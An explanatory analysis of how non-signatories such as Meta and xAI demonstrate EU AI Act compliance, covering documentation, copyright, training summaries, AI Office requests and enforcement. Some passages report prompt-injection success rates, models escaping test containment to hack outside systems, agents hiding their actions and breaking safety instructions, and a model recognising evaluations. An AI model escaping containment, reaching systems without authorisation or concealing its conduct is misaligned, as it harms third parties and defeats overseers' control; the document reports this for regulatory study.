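Muse Spark carried out 26% of harmful multi-step requests in one test, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded against it 11.7% of the time in one test, compared with 2% against GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 4.6.

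Meta has since released the Muse agent, which *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026) advertises to Europeans for tasks such as booking a ski weekend, so the assumption that made the poor results less important no longer holds. The agent may use a later version of the model, and Meta has added other protections, which *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) sets out to explain. A gap analysis for the agent would have to cite tests of the version and protections that European users have, and could use the April figures only as a baseline.

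Open weights create the same difficulty, because the April report covers a model that runs on Meta's own servers. Meta's framework accounts for this by requiring an updated report when a model moves from closed to open release. Meta also promises there to train such a model further in dangerous fields before release, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. For Muse Spark Open, the results of that training would be the most important evidence in the form.

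Meta's framework can also miss models that the law covers. One of its two criteria for covering a model is training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The other depends on dangerous capabilities and evidently covered Muse Spark. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two compute thresholds and is no longer among the most capable models, so it could fall outside the framework. Meta must still bring it into line with Article 55 by August 2027 unless the Commission accepts that it poses no systemic risk. Before filling in any rows, a provider should check that its framework applies to every model the Act covers.

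## Documentation and copyright duties outside the Code: the case of xAI

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, whatever its level of risk. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It can therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but must demonstrate compliance with Article 53 by other means.

### Why xAI signed one chapter

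xAI announced its decision on X at the end of July 2025. As The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, the company supported AI safety but found other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It also described the copyright provisions as clear "over-reach". Like Meta, it did not specify which measures it meant. The European Commission responded with a sentence below its list of signatories: xAI will have to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties through alternative adequate means.

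xAI may have been thinking of the worldwide effect of European copyright rules. The law firm Freshfields suggests that, under Recital 106 of the Act, a company that offers a model in the EU might have to respect European opt-outs from AI training everywhere. But if so, the requirement comes from the Act, and xAI can't escape it by rejecting a chapter of the Code. Its objection to the Transparency chapter is harder to understand, since that chapter mostly asks for information the Act already requires.

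### Documentation for the AI Office and for customers

A provider needs two sets of documentation. Annex XI of the Act lists what the AI Office can ask for, and Annex XII lists what companies building on the model should receive. According to Crowell & Moring, both cover the model's tasks, the kinds of systems it can go into, its acceptable use policy, architecture, parameters, input and output formats, distribution and licence. Both also include the origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. Annex XI adds the main design choices, the training compute and the energy used. The exemption for open-source models does not apply to a company like xAI if its models carry systemic risk.

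The Code's Model Documentation Form puts all of this in one document and marks who should receive each item. Customers should get their part without asking, while the AI Office has to request its part. Signatories also publish contact details for such requests. Even signatories don't have to use the form, because the Code provides only that they "may choose" to complete it.

A non-signatory can document its model in any format. The safest substitute for the Commission's Model Documentation Form follows Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act item by item, names the exact model version and dates each change. A separate version for customers would leave out trade secrets meant for the regulator. The company could also fill in the Commission's form without signing the Code, since anyone can download the form.

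xAI has published a model card for Grok 4.5 that covers the model's capabilities, intended use and safeguards. This gives customers some of what they need, but a model card written for the public is a poor substitute for the full documentation. xAI may have a complete file, and outsiders can't tell because the Act does not require it to publish one. Its customers are in a better position to notice a gap. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

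Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, also says the Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply "with its three chapters another way". Taken literally, this would make the chapters the legal standard, which they are not.

### What a copyright policy needs

EU law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, which lawyers widely take to cover AI training. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that rights holders can opt out of the exception by reserving their rights. A developer then needs permission to train on their works. The copyright policy has to ensure that the company finds and respects these opt-outs.

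Besides its rules on crawling and outputs, the Copyright chapter asks signatories to put their copyright policy in a single document, name a contact for rights holders and handle their complaints. It encourages signatories to publish a summary but does not require it. Signatories must also check the policy against national copyright laws themselves, because the EU's copyright directives allow those laws to differ.

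Companies could design such a policy before the Code existed. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, looked for ways to honour opt-outs that would be effective, work at scale and suit different groups of rights holders. A non-signatory's policy should at least specify:

- which opt-out signals its crawlers read, and since when;
- how it checks datasets that it buys or downloads;
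- what it does with data it already holds when the owner opts out later;
- who answers complaints, and how quickly.

The company also needs evidence that staff follow the policy, such as crawler logs and records of rejected datasets. A complaints procedure is worth having even without the Code, because rights holders who get no answer from the company can now use the AI Office's own complaint tool.

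### The training summary has no alternative

The Code does not cover the public summary of training content. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to follow the AI Office's template for this summary, so a non-signatory cannot use its own format or rely on a gap analysis to explain a missing answer.

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts. The first covers the provider, the model, and the types and amounts of data. The second covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic (AI-generated) data and any other sources. The third covers how the provider respects opt-outs and removes illegal content. It includes a question on whether the provider has signed the Code, and a provider that ticks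 "No" must still describe its measures.

The template does not require a list of individual works. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise amounts. The top range for text, for example, is more than 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that both Grok 4.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters fall in this range.

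Its request for domain names is more demanding. Larger companies must list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content taken. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope, but a company that names no domains does not meet it under any interpretation.

### What xAI has published

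xAI used to disclose almost nothing about its data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it zero points for explaining how it acquires data, because it had provided no information. Its first training summary, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026, six days before the model entered the EU market.

xAI answered most questions in the summary, but many of its answers contain little information. When asked to list large public datasets, it wrote that it used "publicly available sources from the Internet". It described the crawled domains only by type, such as patent databases and community sites. Its one example of respecting opt-outs was that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out.

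A second version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), followed on 12 August, ten days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. xAI had changed its name by then. The document covers Grok 4.6, which the company made by training Grok 4.5 further, partly on anonymised data from the coding tool Cursor. The new version names one crawled site, X, and adds that the company respects instructions not to train on web content. It also says the company uses an American government list of piracy sites "as a signal" when deciding what to exclude.

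xAI can be more specific when it wants to be. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), published between the two versions, names four public speech datasets, among them Mozilla's Common Voice and a collection of recordings from the European Parliament. These are well-known research datasets that are unlikely to cause a dispute.

A lawsuit in California may help explain why xAI is so vague about Grok 4.5. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI is challenging a state law that requires similar summaries of training data. xAI argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals choose their data. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law for now, and an appeals court heard the case in November.

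The argument about trade secrets would be difficult to repeat in Brussels. The Commission already weighed confidentiality against the public interest when it designed the template, so a company that leaves out more is asking for a further concession to confidentiality. California's lawyers also objected that xAI had not identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal, and the AI Office could raise the same objection.

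### How Meta's disclosures compare

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, last updated on 8 July 2026, gives 8 April as the date the model entered the EU market, eight months before the Muse agent arrived there. The summary was therefore due in April. The surviving document is the second version, and AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, notes that the first is missing. Meta may have published the summary on time, but the current document does not prove that.

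| Question in the template | xAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 (August 2026) | Meta, Muse Spark (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | None named | None named |
| Name of the crawler | "xAI Web Crawler" | Link to a page for developers |
| Main domains crawled | Types of site, plus X | Link to the same page |
| Respect for opt-outs | X users' choices and unspecified instructions on websites | Link to the same page |
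| User data | Conversations with Grok | Conversations with the model; data from services such as Facebook and Instagram |
| Models that made synthetic data | Grok 4.3 and unnamed others | "A collection of generative AI models" |

Meta's answers are weaker on the points that matter most to rights holders. Its summary also gives the amounts of images, video and audio in tokens, although the template asks for numbers of images and hours of recordings. The summary is clearer about Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram, perhaps because that was already public. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Meta would train on public posts by adults in the EU, after privacy complaints delayed the plan.

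Meta has disclosed more about its crawler elsewhere. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which draws on material about Llama 4, found that Meta had not disclosed its public datasets in that material either. But the report identifies the crawler as Meta-ExternalAgent and explains that website owners can instruct it through robots.txt. Meta could have included the equivalent details for Muse Spark in the summary.

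AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Grok 4.5 got a C for both. Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. The best grades went to small developers with open data, including the French company Pleias, which signed the Code, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which is not on the list of signatories. Signing evidently has little effect on the quality of a summary.

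The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none. All 46 come from companies that signed the whole Code. But the list is preliminary and omits several Chinese developers whose summaries the lab had also failed to find, so it does not prove that non-signatories are more diligent. It also omits Grok 4.3, for which the lab has no summary, though that model might not need one yet if it shares a pre-training run with a Grok model from before August 2025.

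xAI and Meta could point out that large signatories do no better, but the duty is the same for everyone and others' failures are no defence. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

### Opt-outs that machines can read

The law lets copyright owners opt out in several ways. The Code requires signatories to follow robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable signals. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* discusses owners who reserve their rights in a website's terms and conditions, which most crawlers don't process. A non-signatory that checks only robots.txt should be able to explain why that is enough.

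xAI now promises to respect instructions on websites but does not specify which kinds, although the template asks for the protocols. Its other example does little for copyright. The opt-out on X belongs to the account holder, so a photographer whose picture somebody else has posted can't use it. Website owners also need a crawler's exact identifier to block it in robots.txt. If "xAI Web Crawler" is only a description, they can't use it to single out xAI's crawler.

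Meta relies on a link to a page that it says it may update "from time to time", so a rights holder who reads the page later cannot tell which rules applied when Meta collected the data. Attaching a dated copy of the page to the summary would fix this.

Neither company explains how it handles opt-outs in datasets that others collected, although the template covers these too. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) cites a report that Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, had ignored paywalls and blocks. If so, a developer could set its own crawler to respect opt-outs and still receive protected pages from the archive.

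### Where the data came from

The exception for text and data mining covers only works the developer can lawfully access, so respecting every opt-out does not make a pirated book legal to use. The Code therefore requires signatories to avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers.

xAI's substitute is the American list. Its summary describes the sites it excludes as "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright", which is the wording of the chapter it rejected as over-reach. The measure could work as an alternative, but xAI does not promise to exclude every site on the list, and an American list may miss sites that a European court has ruled against. xAI could repair both weaknesses by adding the European decisions and treating a listing as grounds for automatic exclusion.

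Meta's summary does not mention pirate sites. It also names no public datasets, so rights holders can't check those datasets for pirated works. AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had assessed by August 2026 mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

Annex XI covers the origin of the data, so the AI Office can request names and records that the company would not publish in its public summary. A vague summary may therefore lead to a more detailed request, and the company should have dataset names, collection dates and licences ready.

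### Outputs that repeat protected works

The template has no question about outputs, and neither company discusses them in its summary. The copyright policy must still cover outputs, so a company that has not signed the Copyright chapter has to supply evidence on its own initiative.

A good test would use books, song lyrics and images that were probably in the training data. Testers would ask for them directly, then give the model an opening passage and see how much of the rest it reproduces. They would then repeat the test with common tricks for getting round refusals. The company would record how often the model produced long matching passages and what the company changed as a result. Terms of service that ban infringing use are no substitute for this testing, because a user may not recognise a protected text when the model produces one.

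Removing duplicates from the training data also helps, since models tend to memorise material that appears many times. xAI says it does this for some of its datasets, but does not report measurements of how often Grok reproduces protected works. Output filters can catch some of the remaining reproductions, but not in copies of Muse Spark Open that other people run. Meta would therefore need to show that the model rarely reproduces protected works even without a filter.

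## Reporting to the AI Office and answering its requests for information

The Act requires a provider that has not signed the Code to demonstrate its compliance, so the provider must give the AI Office evidence. The provider first files a report on how it intends to comply. The Office can then discuss the measures with the provider informally and, if questions remain, demand documents and answers under Article 91.

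### Filing the compliance report

Section 5.1 of the Guidelines covers providers that have not signed the Code. Their report can consist mainly of a gap analysis. The European Commission wants providers to submit the report through EU SEND, a platform that keeps documents confidential and protects against tampering and impersonation. An authorised representative can file it for the provider.

Providers use the same platform to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, to ask for a reassessment and to report serious incidents. Signatories also use it to submit their safety frameworks and Model Reports. The Commission offers technical guidance on uploading files, but it has set no format for the non-signatory's report, and its list of filings gives no deadline. It would be hard to criticise a non-signatory for lateness if it filed by the time its model entered the EU market, as signatories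 normally do with their Model Reports.

The Commission describes the report as covering how a provider "intend[s] to comply". Intentions may be enough while a model is still in training, but a plan to hire outside testers next year doesn't show that a model already on the EU market complies now. The report should therefore list measures already in force, with their start dates, separately from those only planned.

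A report also goes out of date. The European Commission expects to need more detailed information from non-signatories than from signatories, including information about changes to a model throughout its life. A provider can answer some of these questions in advance by sending an update with each major version, stating what changed and which earlier test results still apply. The filings are confidential, so the public cannot tell which non-signatories have made them.

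### The technical compliance dialogue

The AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It has held them since 2025, and the European Commission expected them to continue and perhaps intensify once its formal powers began. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

These dialogues are the Office's own practice. The Act provides for a different procedure, the structured dialogue, which the Office may start before it requests access to a model or corrective measures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that when a provider makes commitments in a structured dialogue on corrective measures, the Commission can make them legally binding.

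A provider can decline to answer an informal question, but doing so makes a formal request more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some of the first formal requests went to developers that had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The Office also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had voluntarily provided after safety incidents in the summer of 2026 insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

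A non-signatory should keep a written record of each exchange with the AI Office, including the questions, the answers and the documents it handed over. The record helps show that the company cooperated, and lets staff answering a later formal request check what colleagues have already told the Office.

### Simple requests and what follows them

Article 91 lets the Commission demand technical documentation, training data summaries, model reports and other evidence of compliance from any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the Code. A request must state its purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider's lawyers can send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its accuracy.

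According to Mätzler, the first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. EU competition law also uses this term. Under that law, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request made by formal decision, but not for ignoring a simple request. It can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to either kind.

Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act. If a provider doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and can fine the provider if it still doesn't answer. A false or misleading answer can lead to a fine without a second request. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts the maximum fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

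| Stage | If the provider does not answer | If the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | A formal request may follow | A formal request may follow |
| Simple request | The Commission can send a second request | Possible fine |
| Second request | Possible fine | Possible fine |

Treating the first request as optional would still be unwise. The law firm WSGR warns that failing to comply with a request may lead to enforcement action and fines, and it does not limit this warning to second requests. Companies also have a legal duty to supply what the Commission formally requests, even if it usually gives them another chance before imposing a penalty.

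WSGR advises companies to decide in advance who is responsible for a reply, when to involve senior staff, and who checks the law and the facts. The factual check is likely to be the hardest part for a large developer. The number of people who can copy a model's weights, for example, may change each month, so the reply should state the date the figure applies to. If the company cannot find some of the information before the deadline, it should say what is missing and ask for more time. A reply that does not mention the gap could count as incomplete.

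Replies should also agree with the compliance report, the company's public safety reports and its earlier informal answers. Suppose Meta's compliance report said that outside experts had tested Muse Spark, and a reply about a later version implied that they had tested that version too, when no new tests had been done. Different teams might have written the two statements in good faith, but together the statements would mislead the AI Office.

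The Office cannot yet check every reply independently. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. A company should assume that someone may check its answer later.

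### The requests of August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Euractiv's report of 26 August also places them in that week. Other accounts give later dates, which seem to be when the requests were announced. Huxiu gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed them to reporters on 1 September.

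The requests had two main subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and security, which Virkkunen described to Euractiv. The Commission wanted to know:

- how the companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
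- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

The Act leaves outside testing optional, but the Office asked about outside evaluators, and at least some of the companies it questioned had not signed the Code. A non-signatory can answer that it tests its models internally and that the Act allows this. It can't refuse to discuss the subject, because the Office may need the information to judge whether the internal tests are good enough.

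The question about monitoring is difficult for a developer that publishes its weights. If Meta described the monitoring on its own servers, the answer would be accurate for the closed Muse models but misleading for Muse Spark Open.

More than 30 companies received questions on how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions on copyright. Meta and xAI had both published summaries for current models by July, so the Commission would not have contacted them for lacking those summaries. Either could still have received a request because of another model or an unanswered question.

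It is unclear whether the 30 include the safety requests. Euractiv presents the copyright requests as a separate group of more than 30, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the questionnaires to more than 30 companies were mostly about safety and copyright, which suggests a single total. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, so some companies may have received one request covering both subjects.

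### Who received them

The Commission has not published a list of recipients of its information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reported that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Huxiu also names Google, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

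It is not public whether Meta received a request. In August, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Inside IT's account of the October interview does not mention Meta.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This suggests that a company can sometimes avoid a formal request by answering questions informally. But OpenAI and Anthropic both received formal requests, even though Regnier said the Commission maintained close contact with them about their incidents.

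The remark also does not identify the providers that were in close dialogue. Signatories are the most likely, since they send the Office frameworks and Model Reports and therefore have more to discuss. A non-signatory that files a detailed report and answers follow-up questions could also be in close dialogue. If Meta received no request, it may already have told the Office what the Office wanted to know, or the Office may not have got round to asking yet.

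### The incidents behind the requests

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the first case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. These findings help explain why the AI Office asked about containment as well as theft by outsiders.

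The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn. Independent experts who advise the Office contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain how they had since changed their risk assessment, safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

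On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The requests alone do not mean that either company broke the law.

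Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market. Barry Scannell of William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it can step in if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

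Scannell's argument is strong for a model that its developer never meant to release, and Huxiu describes the OpenAI model that way. The argument is weaker for a new version of a model already on sale, because the Guidelines treat the two as the same model if they come from one pre-training run. In that case, the developer could hardly call tests of the new version research on a model that has not reached the market.

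This distinction could matter to Meta. Borak counts Meta's models among those involved in the hacking incidents, and Huxiu writes that Muse Spark broke into outside systems during an evaluation. Neither account establishes which systems the model entered, when, or what damage it did. The reports justify asking questions, but they have too little detail to compare Meta's case with the other two.

No public record shows whether or how Meta notified the AI Office. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face hack. Meta would have had the same duty only if the event was a serious incident involving a model with systemic risk that the Act already covered. Meta says Muse Spark entered the EU market on 8 April 2026, so the date of the event could decide whether the research exclusion applies. The duty would also depend on the amount of harm.

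A non-signatory in this position would be wise to send the Office a short report even if it believes it has no duty to. The report could state that the company does not accept that the Act applies. If the company sent no report and the Office later decided that one was required, the company would have to defend both the incident and the decision not to report it.

### Do non-signatories face more questions?

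Before enforcement began, the Commission warned that companies that don't sign the Code may receive more requests for information and model access throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Christoph expected a visible difference in treatment to persuade more companies to sign, and named Meta as the most prominent company facing heavier scrutiny.

The public record is thin:

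| Company | Position on the Code | Formal request | Reported incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Confirmed | Hack of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Confirmed | Access to three organisations |
| Several Chinese companies | Not signed | Confirmed, without names | Not known |
| Meta | Not signed | Not public | Reported, without details |

Signing the Code does not protect a company from formal questions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, yet they have faced the most detailed questions the Commission has made public and may be the first to face formal investigations. This doesn't disprove the Commission's warning, because the companies' incidents would have led any competent regulator to ask questions.

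Non-signatories received requests as well. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in September, so the Chinese recipients were presumably all outside the Code. The list had 22 names, counting xAI. If it was the same in August, at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had signed nothing, even if every signatory received a request, and the true number could be much higher.

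The count of nine or more companies does not show that the Commission singled out non-signatories. Nobody outside the Commission knows how many non-signatories provide general-purpose models in the EU, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them it questioned. The copyright requests also went to companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. If non-signatories were more likely to fall into either group, they would receive more requests even if the Commission disregarded who had signed.

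Comparing Meta with OpenAI doesn't settle the matter either. Meta may have had a similar incident and received no request, which could mean the Office was gentler with a non-signatory than with a signatory. Or Meta may have received a longer request than OpenAI did. Neither possibility can be ruled out without seeing the requests and knowing something about what each company had already told the Office informally.

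The Office's limited staff may also reduce any difference between signatories and non-signatories for now. Christoph describes the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit has good reason to focus on companies with known incidents or missing documents, whether or not they have signed. The Commission's warning also concerned a model's entire life, and the first four months of enforcement are only a short part of that.

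Not signing the Code may add more to the work of answering each request than to the number of requests. OpenAI, a signatory, can refer to a framework and a Model Report that the Office already has, in a structure it knows. Meta, which did not sign, has to explain its own terms and thresholds first, unless it has already done so in its compliance report. The Commission could make the comparison easier by publishing how many requests it sends to signatories and to non-signatories each year, without naming any company.

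## Model evaluations, corrective measures and fines

If a provider's answers do not satisfy the AI Office, the Commission can test the model, ask the provider to change it or take it off the market, and impose a fine. It does not have to open formal proceedings before testing a model or asking for changes.

Suppose, for example, that the AI Office asked how Meta had assessed Muse Spark for harmful manipulation, the clearest gap in Meta's public documents. If Meta sent its fraud tests and an assurance that other internal processes covered the rest, the Office would still not know how well the model can change people's political views.

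### Grounds for an evaluation

Under the current text of *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if formal requests have not produced enough information. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk at EU level. Such an investigation usually follows a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the panel of independent scientists that advises the Office. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent.

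A provider that answers every question fully can therefore prevent a compliance check but not an investigation of systemic risk. In the example, Meta could run the missing persuasion experiment and send the Office the results. The Office might accept them as evidence of compliance but still want to test the model itself, especially if the scientists had sent an alert.

If the Office first opens a structured dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards, the provider should use it to propose a form of access that would answer the Office's questions, because the Commission sets the terms of access afterwards.

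### How deep the access can go

The Commission requests access to a model by a decision that states the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines for refusing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which details the procedure, requires the decision to specify the technical means of access and the parts of the model concerned. The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

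The Commission can ask for:

- access through an API, as a customer would have;
- internal access;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running.

Access can include everything the provider's own employees have, and the list of access types is not exhaustive. The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. API access would probably be enough to test for manipulation, since evaluators need to see what the model writes to people. Testing for loss of control could justify more access. Muse Spark often recognised when Apollo Research was testing it, and evaluators who can change the model's internal state may be able to suppress that recognition and see whether the model behaves differently. The Commission would find it much harder to justify demanding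 the weights if it only wanted to know how Meta's crawler treats robots.txt.

The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Developers commonly ban users who repeatedly ask for help with weapons, so they would have to exempt the evaluators from these bans. The Commission could argue that this rule also entitles it to a version of the model without refusal training, if it needs to know what an attacker could get from the model.

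The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to do well on them. But logs also help the provider detect theft of the model, which Article 55 requires it to protect. The provider should ask the Commission to specify which logs must stop and for how long, and keep the rest of its security monitoring running.

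The Commission needs less help from Meta to evaluate Muse Spark Open because anyone can download its weights. It would still need Meta's cooperation to examine the closed Muse models or the internal versions from before safety training.

### Choosing the outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a standing list drawn up after an open call, or use its ordinary procurement procedures.

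When judging an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and whether it has appointed the expert before. It also considers contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule might have left very few candidates, since the organisations most experienced in testing advanced models often gained that experience by working with developers. Christoph considers the pool of qualified evaluators even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

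A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This high bar makes objecting an unreliable way to protect trade secrets. The experts' duties to keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols offer better protection. The Commission checks experts' security arrangements before appointing them and can dismiss them if those arrangements become inadequate.

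### Changing a model or taking it off the market

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can, where necessary and appropriate, request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
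- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The provision that lets the Commission request compliance measures does not mention Article 55. If Meta had not properly assessed manipulation, the Commission would therefore have no express power to request a better assessment. It would first have to evaluate Muse Spark and find serious cause for concern, or fine Meta for breaching Article 55. The Commission could argue that its power to take a model off the market includes the power to request something milder. The wording supports Meta's position, but Meta would have little reason to object, since a request is less burdensome than a fine.

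The Commission does not have to evaluate a model before requesting its withdrawal. But EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so it would normally have to explain why a milder measure was not enough. Withdrawing Muse Spark would deprive Europeans of the Muse agent that runs on it, but withdrawing Muse Spark Open would have less effect because existing copies would stay in use.

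After a structured dialogue, the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the law. Meta could, for instance, promise to test every new version of its model for its ability to persuade, and to stop the model from using stored information about a person during political conversations. If the Commission made those promises binding, it could enforce them even though Meta refused to sign the Code.

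Article 93 provides for binding commitments only on measures that address systemic risk. A provider in a copyright dispute can change its practices, but it cannot obtain a decision under that article closing the case based on those changes.

### Interim measures

Under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. The article does not limit how long the measures can last.

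A provider could challenge the legal basis of such an order. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Act empowers the Commission only to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for evaluations and fines. The provider could argue that an order to stop selling a model is more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, and interim measures only let it do so sooner. No court has ruled on this. A provider that ignored the order while waiting for a ruling would take a serious risk, particularly if the model then caused harm.

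### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission can start fining proceedings on its own initiative or after a complaint. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool as well as its complaint channels, so a case could begin with evidence from a provider's staff or customers. A company that builds on the provider's model and complains under Article 89 can give its views before the Commission closes the case.

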